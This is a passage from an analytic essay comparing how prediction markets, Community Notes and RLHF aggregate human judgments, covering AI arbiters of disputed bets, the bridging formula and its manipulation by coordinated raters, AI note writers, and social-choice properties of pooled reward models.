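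The proposal also pays voters to check evidence. In simulations where checking cost each voter $1 on average, paying voters a total of about $120 per market attracted enough of them in 99% of cases. When the average cost was $4, the total needed was about $480, which is less than one forfeited bond of $750.

These results assume that somebody appeals every manipulated result and that the reviewers always rule correctly. Users must therefore place much of their trust in the reviewers instead of the token holders. Liu and colleagues also exclude ambiguous markets, because reviewers can't fairly punish a voter for being wrong about what counts as a suit.

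### AI models as arbiters of bets

Wen and colleagues tested whether AI models could replace the token holders. They gave 259 disputed markets to five models with web search and told the models to use only information from before the decision. Each model answered three times, and the researchers took its most frequent answer.

| Model | Matched the final outcome | Gave the same answer all three times |
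|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.58% | 87.64% |
| Qwen Max | 89.19% | 96.14% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 88.03% | 95.75% |
| GPT-4o | 78.38% | 64.09% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 71.43% | 86.10% |

The search version of GPT-4o was more consistent than the ordinary version but matched fewer outcomes, so consistency is a poor guide to quality. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The sample also includes markets that were challenged only once. These end without a token vote if nobody challenges the second proposal, and they are probably easier.

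The match rate measures how often the models agreed with UMA, not how often they were right, because the researchers used UMA's outcomes as the answer key. A model that judged the mineral deal correctly would be marked wrong. Suppose UMA was right in 90% of these markets and every question had two possible answers. A model that matched 89.58% of the outcomes would be right 99.58% of the time if it disagreed with UMA on every market that UMA got wrong, but only 79.58% of the time if it repeated all of UMA's mistakes.

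Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, used 1,189 questions from Kalshi, a competing platform whose staff settle the bets. Kalshi's rulings are at least independent of token holders, though they may contain mistakes too. Kota gave three models the same evidence. The best one matched 82.42% of the rulings, and combining their separate answers, weighted by confidence, raised this to 83.43%. The gain was small because the models tended to make the same mistakes, with correlations between their errors of 0.53 to 0.69.

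When the models debated, the figure fell to about 76%, lower than any of them achieved alone, because some switched from correct answers to other models' confident wrong ones. Discussion had helped slightly in the simulated jury for used goods, so its effect seems to depend on the models and the task.

Agreement was more useful for deciding which questions to send to people. All three models agreed with high confidence on 47% of the questions, and on those they matched Kalshi 97.87% of the time. The overall figure implies a match rate of about 71% on the rest. But the confident group still contained about a dozen mismatches, which a rule based on agreement would never send to a person.

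### Paying raters to agree

An AI developer might want to pay raters a bonus for agreeing with each other, because the method is cheap and needs no answer key. On a factual question, this works only if most raters check the facts. A rater who finds that a medical answer relies on a retracted study would probably lose the bonus by reporting it if the others are unlikely to check.

On contested questions, the bonus distorts the data even if every rater is competent. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer an answer that lays out the arguments about eating meat, and 40 prefer one that takes a side. A rater who knows this has a 60% chance of matching a randomly chosen colleague by picking the first answer and a 40% chance by picking the second. If 35 of the 40 switch for this reason, the developer records a split of 95 to 5. In the Bradley-Terry formula, the first answer's lead grows from 0.41 points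 to 2.94, although nobody has changed their mind. A coordinated minority could also exploit the bonus by widely publicizing how it will rate, so that others expect it to win.

For factual questions, the developer can mix in answers that specialists have already checked and pay raters for judging those correctly. It can also have specialists review a random sample of the other ratings, including unanimous ones. For contested questions, a flat payment like Taobao's is safer. The developer can still catch careless raters by repeating a comparison later and flagging those who contradict themselves unusually often. Researchers have designed payment schemes that reward truthful reports without an answer key, but Rahman and colleagues note that hardly anyone uses them, partly because they are complex and can fail when voters rely on the same source of information.

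A developer that selects AI judges by how well they agree with each other may likewise end up with several models that share the same blind spots. It should also ask human raters about conflicts of interest, which UMA does not do. eBay's software excluded jurors who had traded with either party, and a developer could similarly exclude a competitor's employees from rating its model against that competitor's.

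## Community Notes and agreement across opposing groups

On Community Notes, the volunteer fact-checking system of the social network X, it matters who makes up the majority, whereas UMA rewards people for voting with any majority. Volunteers write short notes with links to sources under posts they consider misleading. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and X shows a note to everyone only if its ratings pass a test. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since introduced similar systems.

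Community Notes started as a pilot called Birdwatch in January 2021, when X was still called Twitter. At first a note needed 84% positive ratings, which a large enough group of like-minded people could supply by themselves. On 28 February 2022 the company switched to a bridging rule, which rewards approval from people who usually disagree.

### How the formula scores a note

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, set out the model behind the rule. It predicts how rater u will rate note n, where 1 means helpful, 0.5 somewhat helpful and 0 not helpful:

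predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the overall mean, i_u is the rater's leniency and i_n is the note's helpfulness. f_u and f_n are the positions of the rater and the note on a scale with zero in the middle. Their product is positive when both are on the same side of zero, which raises the predicted rating, and negative when they are on opposite sides, which lowers it.

Raters don't tell X where they stand. A computer looks for the values that best reproduce all the ratings so far, by minimizing the sum, over all ratings, of

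(actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (μ² + i_u² + i_n²) + 0.03 × (f_u² + f_n²)

People who tend to rate the same notes alike are placed close together on the scale. In practice the scale closely matches politics, with left-leaning raters below zero and right-leaning raters above it. The second and third parts of the expression are penalties that keep the values small. Because the penalty on helpfulness is five times the penalty on position, the model attributes approval to shared views where possible, and only the remaining approval counts toward the note's helpfulness.

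X shows a note if its helpfulness is at least 0.40, its position is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it passes some further checks. For example, suppose that the mean and every rater's leniency are zero, and that 80% of raters are at +1 and 20% are at −1.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Position | 0.6 | 0 |
| Predicted rating from raters at +1 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Predicted rating from raters at −1 | −0.50 | 0.45 |
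| Average predicted rating | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Does X show it? | No | Yes |

Note A has the slightly higher average, but its helpfulness is far too low and its position is outside the permitted range. (The model is a simple sum, so a prediction can fall below zero, which means near-certain rejection.) If 80% of the raters were at −1 instead, Note A's average would drop to −0.26, while Note B's would still be 0.45. Average approval depends on which side has more raters, so X applies the threshold to helpfulness, which estimates how someone in the middle of the scale would rate the note.

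The score also depends on how many people have rated the note. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that the penalty has the same effect as adding about nine ratings of zero helpfulness to every note:

i_n = r × k / (k + 9)

where k is the number of real ratings and r is the average amount by which they exceed what the mean, leniency and positions predict. A note with r = 0.60 reaches the threshold after 18 ratings. A note with r = 0.45 needs 72.

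### Missing and late notes

Most notes never reach the public. Of the 1.85 million that volunteers had written by January 2025, 7.9% had helpful status, 4.0% were rated not helpful and 88.1% still needed more ratings (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026, *Gaming Consensus*). The helpful share had risen to 10.9% by mid-2026, according to Social Media Lab's *About the NoteTracker Dashboard*.

Some of the hidden notes deserve to be hidden, but many don't. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of misleading posts that had accurate notes, which found that users never saw the notes on 74% of the posts. A lack of ratings explains part of this. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 waiting notes that met every other condition of the main model, and found that a third had good enough ratings but too few of them. Waiting rarely helped,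 since 69% of the older notes in this group received no further ratings from qualified raters after the third day.

Notes that do appear tend to be late. Up to January 2025, the average delay was 26 hours, whereas a post on X gets half its reposts within about six hours. According to research that Laprevotte reviews, notes have typically become visible after about 80% of a post's engagement has occurred.

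*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) summarizes two of the main studies of how notes affect sharing. Slaughter and colleagues found that reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, compared with an estimate of how the post would have spread without it. Chuai and colleagues found an average reduction of 62%, and that the odds of the author deleting the post roughly doubled. Both reductions apply only after a note becomes visible. If 80% of the reposts have already happened by then, cutting the rest by 46% reduces the total by only about 9%, and the reductions don't apply to posts whose notes never appear.

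### Whether the published notes are accurate

The best evidence on the accuracy of notes comes from a 2024 study in which Matthew Allen and colleagues had medical professionals check notes about Covid-19 vaccines. The professionals judged 97% of them entirely accurate, which is a very good result on a subject where people disagree bitterly. But there are plenty of authoritative sources on vaccines to link to, so the figure may not carry over to notes on a post about, say, a politician's motives.

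It is harder to say how much of the notes' quality is due to the bridging rule. Wojcik and colleagues tested the rule by surveying people randomly assigned to see or not see a note. Notes selected by the bridging rule made people less likely to agree with misleading claims, and people of different politics found them more helpful than notes selected by the old 84% rule.

Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, compared the months before and after the switch, using 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors. Contributors became less clearly divided into two camps, with a measure of this division falling from 0.74 to 0.65, but the share of negative interactions rose from 32% to 39%. Ten independent evaluators judged 80 notes from each period. The later notes scored higher on average, 28.8 against 15.5, but with so few notes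 the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.155). Other things on the platform also changed during those months, so the changes in behavior can't be confidently attributed to the new rule either.

Bertani and colleagues suggest that the harshness arises because new contributors can't write notes until their ratings have matched enough final outcomes, and spotting a flaw in a note takes less work than confirming that its sources support it. If that's right, Community Notes has a mild version of UMA's problem, because it also rewards people for being on the winning side.

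### Raters who try to change the outcome

Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes an attempt to remove a note. A post claimed that Jacqueline Kennedy had sought methamphetamine disguised as vitamin B shots, and a note refuting it gained helpful status in about three hours. The channel Shadow of Ezra then asked its more than 160,000 subscribers on Telegram, a messaging app, to rate the note as not helpful. About a day later, the note lost its status. Journalists found at least twenty other such appeals by this channel and one other. The timing suggests that the appeal worked, but notes also lose their status without such appeals as more people rate them.

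Truong and colleagues used simulations to find out how large such a group would have to be. They gave each of 20,000 imaginary notes a true helpfulness and position, had 10,750 imaginary raters judge them, and ran X's published code on the ratings. Since they knew which notes deserved to appear, they could count the code's mistakes.

When 2,000 honest raters each rated all of 2,000 notes, the code hid only 1.3% of the helpful ones. With ratings as thinly spread as on X, it hid 30% to 40% even though all raters were honest and neither side was polarized. The researchers then added raters who marked down notes that deserved to appear:

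- If these raters attacked all helpful notes, about 12% of them were enough to keep every helpful note from appearing.
- If they attacked only notes from one side of the scale, it took about 20%. Notes from the other side appeared as before.
- If the honest raters were polarized or preferred to rate notes from a particular side, as few as 5% could suppress at least nine in ten of the targeted notes.

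The breakdown is sudden because X discards the ratings of people who match the final outcome less than two thirds of the time, much as eBay withdrew cases from jurors who failed its tests. This filter works well while dishonest raters are rare. Once there are enough of them to change the outcomes, they match those outcomes and the filter no longer removes their ratings.

The 5% to 20% comes from simulations of invented raters whose honesty and opinions follow simple formulas, so it shouldn't be read as a forecast. X has more than a million raters, so 5% would be some 58,000 people, all of whom would have to rate dishonestly whenever they got the chance. A group that cares about a single note needs far fewer. The simulations do show that a coordinated minority can silence one side without affecting the other, which a system built on agreement between the sides was supposed to prevent.

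Selvam and colleagues, several of whom work on Community Notes at X, studied the opposite problem, in which people push a bad note over the threshold. The formula infers a rater's position from past ratings, so one group can run several accounts and build up rating histories that make them look like opponents. When those accounts agree, the formula counts it as agreement between the two sides. In calculations with real data, fewer than ten added ratings could have raised up to 10.7% of recent notes with below-median scores over the threshold. None of the notes with the very lowest scores could be raised this way.

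They also found that a "not helpful" rating can occasionally raise a note's score. The formula in effect draws a line through the ratings across the scale of raters' viewpoints, and the score is the line's height in the middle. If almost all the raters are on one side, a "not helpful" rating from far out on that side can tilt the line and raise its middle. The formula is therefore not strategyproof, meaning that people can sometimes gain by misreporting their judgment.

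These calculations cover only the central formula and assume that nobody else reacts. X surrounds it with other checks, some of which it added because of this research:

| Safeguard | What X does |
|---|---|
| Detection of linked raters | Looks for accounts that rate suspiciously alike, and drops their ratings or recalculates scores without them |
| Check on heavy users | Recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and waits for more ratings if a note does badly |
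| Support from both sides | Requires at least four helpful ratings from each side of the scale |
| Random sampling | Recalculates the score from ratings that X itself requested, and blocks the note if the result is too different |
| "Incorrect" labels | Raises the threshold if surprisingly many raters mark the note as incorrect |
| Lock | Fixes a note's status two weeks after somebody writes it |

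X's documentation also covers notes that both sides dislike. Community Notes' *Update ranking-notes.md* (2025) introduced a rule that gives a note "not helpful" status if at least three people on each side give it low ratings.

Random sampling looks like the most valuable of these safeguards. It resembles Taobao's random assignment of cases, and Selvam and colleagues estimate that sampling 1% of raters would make manipulation a hundred times as expensive. However, most of the safeguards can only hold a note back, so they protect readers from bad notes better than they protect good notes from people like Shadow of Ezra's subscribers. They also increase the number of notes that never appear.

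### Publishing by precedent

Laprevotte's November 2026 proposal is meant to get more notes published without lowering the standard. A new note would appear if its ratings were at least as strong as those of five notes X had already published. The comparison uses eight measures, four for each side of the scale. On each side, the new note needs at least as much support, no more opposition, at least as many raters, and at least as many raters with strong views.

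A note must also meet three other conditions. No note that X rejected may have had ratings as strong as the new note's. The new note's total support must equal at least about eight typical ratings. And the note must still qualify after one imaginary rating of maximum opposition is added. The first condition uses earlier notes as a precedent for how much support is enough. Unlike a legal precedent, or a precedent for how an AI should behave, it doesn't depend on what those notes said.

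Laprevotte applied the new rule retroactively to 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026. X had published 91,670 of them. The new rule would have published 105,019, including about three quarters of those X published. For notes that both published, the new rule was faster by a median of 0.9 hours. Used alongside X's own system, it would have increased the number of published notes by 35,945, or 39%.

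To check quality, Laprevotte used ratings from contributors whom X had shown notes at random. They rated the additional notes helpful 85.8% of the time, about as often as notes that only X had published (86.5%), but less often than X's notes overall (90.8%) or notes that both methods selected (92.0%). About a third of the additional notes would no longer have qualified two weeks later, and the rest would have matched X's overall rate.

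In Laprevotte's tests, the new rule made it harder for manipulators to suppress notes but easier to promote them. A single established account could suppress 24.4% of the notes it targeted under X's current system, but only 5.6% with the new rule added. Five accounts trying to promote notes succeeded with 17.7% of their targets, up from 4.0%. Mistakes could also build up, because each published note that becomes a precedent can only make it easier for later notes to qualify. A few undeserving notes could permanently lower the standard unless somebody reviews the precedents.

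The 0.9 hours saved is small compared with a delay of 26 hours, and the rule can't help notes that hardly anyone rates. The additional notes would probably matter more.

### Accurate notes that one side rejects

Agreement between opponents is good evidence of accuracy if the two sides tend to make different mistakes, because their votes are then more independent in the sense used by the Condorcet jury theorem. A Democrat and a Republican who both find a note helpful are unlikely to have been misled by the same partisan bias, but they may well have been misled by the same newspaper or share a popular misconception about nutrition. The Community Notes formula can't detect these shared errors.

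The larger problem is with accurate notes that one side doesn't want to accept. Note A, which got high ratings from one side and very low ones from the other, might be partisan spin, or it might be a correct statement about a vote count that the losing party refuses to believe. The ratings could be identical in both cases, and X would hide the note either way.

The published notes seem to fit this. Poynter (2024), a journalism institute, looked at notes around the US election that year and found that the posts with the most notes were about celebrity endorsements, which are easy to check and upset few people. Many checkable claims had no note. ISD, which researches disinformation, analyzed more than a year of data and concluded that the features that make the system credible also limit how well it handles harmful or polarizing content.

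The bridging rule therefore blocks bad notes much more reliably than it approves good ones. This is defensible for a fact-checking label that millions of people will see, because a false correction would damage trust more than a missing one. But the absence of a note is very weak evidence that a post is true.

On a contested question, a high score means only that both sides find the note acceptable. That may be because it is fair to both or because it avoids the point they disagree on.

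### Notes by AI writers

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI programs that write notes, though only people rate them. A new program must first write 50 trial notes, which X checks for working links, abusive language and opinion. After that, its daily quota depends on its "hit rate", the share of its notes rated helpful minus the share rated not helpful. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500.

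The largest of these programs is X's own Community Writer. Miller and colleagues report that in June 2026 it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that reached helpful status, while its notes received 22% of all ratings. It therefore produced almost four times as many helpful notes per rating as all other writers combined. Part of the advantage comes from choosing posts carefully and deleting notes that are doing badly.

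Across the platform, the number of helpful notes per day rose by 86% in the first year. Miller and colleagues partly credit AI writers for this, which is surely right, but X also introduced a second scoring model in November 2025 that publishes notes with fewer ratings. Miller and colleagues also regard the AI notes as an addition to human work, because 42% of the posts with a helpful note have only AI notes. That doesn't quite follow, because the Community Writer is first on 60% of the posts where others also propose a note, and some people may not write one when a good note is already there.

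An independent test suggests that most raters consider AI notes at least as good as human ones. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. X labeled the AI notes as AI-written.

Of the AI notes, 13% reached helpful status, compared with 18% of the human notes. But X gave AI writers access to a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes usually came later and received fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker used only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes had a higher average score than the human notes, 0.21 compared with 0.18. Raters also described the AI notes as neutral and well sourced more often than the human notes.

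Li and Bakker conclude that AI notes received better ratings than human notes across the political spectrum, but the size of the advantage varies a lot in their estimates. On the rating scale from 0 to 1, it was about 0.10 among raters in the middle and on the left, and only about 0.01 among raters on the right. For raters at the far right end of the political scale, their main model implies that human notes did better by 0.17. The bridging rule is based on support from both sides, so an advantage that disappears on one side helps AI notes less than the average suggests. The ratings also measure how helpful people found the notes, and people can find a well-written note helpful even when it is wrong.

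### Training models on community ratings

In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) proposed training AI writers on the ratings their notes receive, which they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. The model would learn to write notes that people with different views find helpful, rather than notes that please the average rater, as in ordinary RLHF.

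X now does something similar. Its Community Writer uses a version of the language model Grok further trained on Community Notes data. A smaller model, trained on past ratings and outcomes, picks the best of up to three drafts. The 52% share of helpful notes depends on the whole system, including which posts are chosen, so it can't be credited to the training alone.

The Community Writer prioritizes posts on which a note is likely to reach helpful status, and the quotas encourage every AI writer to do the same. This saves raters' time, but it may also lead AI writers to avoid divisive claims, where accurate notes are already least likely to appear. X could check this by taking divisive and uncontroversial posts that users have flagged equally often and comparing how often AI writers attempt notes on each kind.

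Developers could use a bridging rule for ordinary chatbots too, by rewarding answers that opposing groups of raters both approve of. Suppose 80% of the raters eat meat without misgivings and 20% think eating meat is wrong. An answer that defends eating meat could get the highest average approval, but a fair account of the arguments would do better under a bridging rule. The developer would not need equal numbers of raters from both groups, but it would need enough from each to estimate their views.

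It would also have to identify the right opposing groups. X uses a single scale because left and right account for most of the disagreement on the platform. Two people can be close on that scale and still disagree completely about eating meat. The formula could use more scales, but Selvam and colleagues warn that it may then start to reward agreement across differences in taste, such as whether people like humor. For a question like this one, it would be safer to ask raters directly what they think about eating meat and look at approval within each group.

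Training a model on agreement across opposing groups could reward vague answers, because an answer with no content offends nobody. The developer can ask raters separately whether an answer is fair to their view and whether they learned anything useful from it, and require both. On a factual question, such as whether a vaccine causes infertility, specialists should decide what is correct before anyone measures agreement. Otherwise the model might learn to leave out facts that one side refuses to believe.

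## Pooled comparisons from paid raters

A bridging rule requires knowing or inferring where each rater stands. In ordinary RLHF, the developer does neither, and instead pools everyone's comparisons and fits a single reward model to them. When raters disagree about values, fitting the model in effect settles the dispute. We can examine RLHF like the other procedures by asking who votes, what they see, what happens to the minority and who can appeal.

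### Who votes and who can appeal

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes Community Alignment, a public dataset from Meta, and compares it with two older datasets, HH-RLHF and PRISM. HH-RLHF comes from Anthropic, and PRISM consists largely of conversations about values.

| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
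| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons per rater | About 1,470 (average) | 19 (median) | 67 (median) |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |
| Do the data show who made each choice? | No | Yes | Yes |

Community Alignment's raters lived in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They picked the best of four answers and earned $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education.

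In HH-RLHF and PRISM, only one person judged each prompt, so no group voted on any pair of answers. Training the reward model combines the choices that different people made on similar prompts.

Most people who will use the model or be affected by it have no vote. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) points out that these people typically don't label the data, and that a few decision-makers make most of the important design choices. Raters also receive no verdict they could appeal. A seller on Taobao at least knew when the jury had ruled against him or her, but a rater in the minority is only shown the next comparison.

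### Pooling as a Borda count

The Borda count is a voting rule that gives each option one point for every option ranked below it on each ballot. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks answers in the same order as a Borda count. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, every pair is compared equally often, and the reward model can give each answer any score.

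The result follows from how the Bradley-Terry formula fits the data. The best-fitting scores make each answer's predicted wins across all opponents equal its actual wins. An answer with more total wins therefore gets a higher score, even if it loses to a particular rival.

Suppose 100 raters judge three answers about eating meat. Answer X defends it, Y lays out the arguments on both sides, and Z condemns it. Fifty-five raters rank the answers X, Y, Z from best to worst, and the other 45 rank them Y, Z, X.

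| Answer | Points from the 55 | Points from the 45 | Total | Average share of votes against the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 110 | 0 | 110 | 55% |
| Y | 55 | 90 | 145 | 72.5% |
| Z | 0 | 45 | 45 | 22.5% |

55% of raters prefer X to Y, but Y wins the Borda count by a wide margin. The fitted reward model scores Y about 0.53 points above X, which implies that 63% of raters prefer Y to X, when 45% actually do.

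If the raters never see Z, X leads by 0.20 points. Further training enlarges the difference. At β = 5, with all answers equally likely at the start, the trained model gives Y 93% of the time if Z was among the answers and 27% of the time if it wasn't, even though nobody's opinion of X or Y has changed.

Y is a reasonable winner here, since no rater puts it last and 45 raters put X last. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favors answers that many people find acceptable over answers backed by a narrow majority. Critics object that this can favor bland answers, as a bridging rule might. The more serious problem is that the result depends on Z, an answer that every rater considers worse than Y.

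### The answers that raters see

A language model usually writes the answers that raters compare, and it may write many versions of the same answer. If raters compared nine near-identical versions of Y, along with X and Z, and had no preference among the nine, each version would win 54.5% of its comparisons on average. X would win 55% and come first. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbors, but someone still has to define "close".

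The developer can also change the winner by simplifying the votes before fitting the reward model. Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent projects first reduce the votes on each pair to a single majority label. This turns the Borda count into the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many rivals they beat. X would then win, because it beats both rivals 55 to 45.

Language models' answers vary much less than people's preferences do. Zhang and colleagues had the polling company YouGov survey 15,000 people in the same five countries. Participants chose among answers to everyday requests, such as travel tips or help with writing. The researchers had selected these answers to represent different values on two scales, one running from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from economic and physical security to self-expression. People's choices spread widely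 in every country. But when 21 language models answered in English, their answers leaned almost entirely towards secular values and self-expression, and covered only 41% of people's preferences.

When a model wrote four answers in the usual way, the set contained at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time on average, so raters who would have preferred one usually couldn't choose it. Asking a model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" raised this to 60%. The developer decides how to generate the answers and so has some control over the outcome before anyone votes, like a Wikipedia editor who words a request for comment.

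### What the theorems prove and leave open

Sometimes no set of scores can fit the votes. If a third of the raters rank three answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the last third C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. To fit these votes, the Bradley-Terry formula would have to score each winner 0.69 points above the loser. That is impossible when the wins form a circle, so the reward model gives all three answers the same score.

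*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) cites a proof that such cycles become almost certain as the number of raters grows. It also shows that a reward model that draws finer distinctions between answers fits people's choices better in one way but runs into more cycles. The paper cites another proof that RLHF respects majorities if only one person judges each comparison, though the majority on each comparison is then just that person.

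In another theorem, Halpern and colleagues report that a reward model can rank one answer below another even when every rater prefers the first, because the model has to score all answers with one set of parameters. The proof does not establish how often this happens.

Comparisons also don't measure how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose that including the information lowers satisfaction by 1 point for each of 80 richer students and raises it by 20 points for each of 20 poorer students. Including it would raise total satisfaction by 320 points but lose the vote 80 to 20.

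Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method that uses only comparisons can always identify the answer with the highest average satisfaction. Developers could ask for ratings on a scale instead, but that would give more influence to people who have extreme views or are willing to exaggerate. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons from each rater can be enough to distinguish a population that hardly cares from one split between strong opposing views. This holds only under certain assumptions about how preferences are structured, and the developer has to keep each rater's choices linked.

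Social choice theory can't settle the question, itself contested, of whether a developer should prefer the answer most often ranked first, the compromise, or the answer that helps the people who care most.

### Alternatives and their costs

The table applies several rules to the example about eating meat. For the rule that protects the worst-off, it measures satisfaction in Borda points.

| Rule | Result | Main cost |
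|---|---|---|
| Pooled comparisons | Y | The result depends on which answers raters see |
| Majority vote on each pair | X | Close votes count the same as clear ones |
| Protect the worst-off group | Y | A few people can hold everyone else back |
| Lottery based on majorities | X every time | Users can get different answers when there is a cycle |
| Favorite of a randomly drawn rater | X 55% of the time, Y 45% | Users get different answers to the same question |
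| Separate reward model for each group | X for one group, Y for the other | Somebody has to define the groups |
| Personalization | Each user's favorite | It may reinforce what users already think |

The lottery in the fourth row chooses the mix of answers that no other mix beats on average. In the cycle of A, B and C, each answer has a one-third chance. X beats both its rivals, so the lottery always picks X, and the 45 raters get the answer they like least. Halpern and colleagues report that, when raters choose very consistently, this lottery has the smallest worst-case loss of average satisfaction of any rule that uses only anonymous comparisons.

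Picking a rater at random to decide gives the minority its share of the outcomes, but it treats weak preferences the same as strong ones. In the Pell Grant example, the chatbot would leave out the information 80% of the time.

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) estimated the preferences of 2,387 Community Alignment raters and compared how well several rules would satisfy them. Under pooled RLHF, some raters did worse than if the model had picked answers at random. Guaranteeing everyone a minimum level of satisfaction protected these raters, but average satisfaction fell as the minimum rose. A few raters with unusual preferences caused most of this loss. Its size is uncertain because the calculation describes each person's preferences with only 15 features.

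Training separate models leaves the developer to decide which one answers each user. The developer could show several answers, let users choose, or combine the answers into one. Personalization avoids that decision when the answer affects only the user, as with how blunt a chatbot should be about their essay. It is a poor way to decide whether a chatbot should help someone harass a neighbor, because the answer also affects the neighbor.

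### When raters misreport their preferences

The Borda count can reward lying. Suppose the 45 raters actually prefer Y to X and X to Z, while the other 55 still prefer X to Y and Y to Z. X wins by 155 points to 145. But if 11 of the 45 falsely rank Z above X, X drops to 144 points and their favorite, Y, wins.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) examines how much damage a single dishonest rater could do. In one example, which I have put in terms of candor and comfort, two raters judge how a chatbot should talk to a patient. One cares only about candor and the other only about comfort. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, and answer B scores 0.75 on candor and 0 on comfort. If both raters are honest, A wins by a total of 1 to 0.75. But if the first rater pretends to dislike comfort as much as he or she likes candor, A's total falls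 to 0.5 and B wins. The dishonest rater's satisfaction rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the other rater's falls from 0.5 to 0.

In the worst case, one lying rater can make the result almost as bad as possible, however many raters there are, by exaggerating a preference about something the others don't care about. Kleine Buening and colleagues also showed that a rule aimed at the worst-off group can be manipulated.

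Any fully strategyproof rule must sometimes follow one fixed rater or choose between two fixed answers, whatever the others want. With k raters, its worst-case average satisfaction is at most 1/k of the best achievable, or 1% with 100 raters.

The proposed remedy is an algorithm that leaves raters a small incentive to lie. It estimates separately how much each rater values each feature of an answer, takes the median for each feature, and chooses the behavior that does best under cautious assumptions about the remaining uncertainty. If five raters give candor weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the mean and the median are both 3. If the last rater claims 50 instead, the mean rises to 12 but the median stays at 3.

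The most a rater can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per rater, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. One part of the error bound grows with the number of raters, so a developer who doubles the number of raters needs four times as many comparisons from each to keep that part constant. The method also assumes that the model can adjust each feature independently, which is doubtful for candor and comfort.

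Another drawback of the median is that it can ignore a minority's strong preferences even when they are sincere, just as it ignores exaggeration. If three raters give Pell Grant information a weight of 0 and two give it a weight of 5, the median is 0.

Wojtowicz and colleagues find that ordinary pooled RLHF is strategyproof in an idealized case, which seems to contradict all this. In that case, raters never choose by mistake, the model later faces the same comparisons as in training, and its overall effect on each person is the same as if a randomly drawn rater answered each question. A rater who lies then only wastes their own chance of being drawn. Lying helps a rater when the developer trains the model to give the top-scoring answer nearly every time, because a few votes can then change which answer that is.

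The danger depends on how much of the data one person supplies. The average HH-RLHF rater made almost 0.9% of all the choices, and the median Community Alignment rater made about 0.03%. A single Community Alignment rater could hardly change much, but a coordinated minority still could.

### Whether disagreement follows group lines

Developers often try to make panels fair by balancing them for age, gender and ethnicity. That works best if people in the same group tend to agree. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three datasets in which several people judged whether the same text was offensive. Two raters agreed 63% to 71% of the time. If every text divided people to the same degree, this would mean splits of between 75–25 and 82–18.

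Belonging to the same demographic group made very little difference to how often raters agreed. Pairs from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than pairs from different groups. No single characteristic explained more than 6.2% of the variation in judgments of the same text.

Small differences between groups still affect averages. If 40% of one group and 46% of another find a text offensive, knowing a person's group hardly helps predict their answer, but a panel drawn only from the second group would produce a different average. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that demographic information improved predictions for groups and whole populations more clearly than for individuals.

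Other research is similarly mixed. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) used 550 raters, ten per scenario, and found that their tendency to choose actions showing a particular trait was similar across nationalities, ages and genders. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on rater disagreement, reports that demographics matter more when people rate subjects such as toxic language than when they judge, for example, whether two words have similar meanings. It also finds that moral and psychological traits are related to how people rate.

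A panel can therefore match the census and still have too few people who object to eating meat. Balancing for demographics is worth doing, but it can't replace asking raters directly about the dispute. Separate reward models for age or gender groups would also leave most of the disagreement within each group.

### Effects on trained models

The choice of rule can change what a model does. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) trained language models on 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people. Keeping the disagreements in the data reduced toxic output by 53% more than replacing them with majority votes did. A five-point scale did 22% better than a yes-or-no question. But the training method mattered far more, and one method reduced toxicity about eight times as much as another. Lower toxicity doesn't show whether people in the minority were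 happier with the answers, so it can't establish that a model is fairer.

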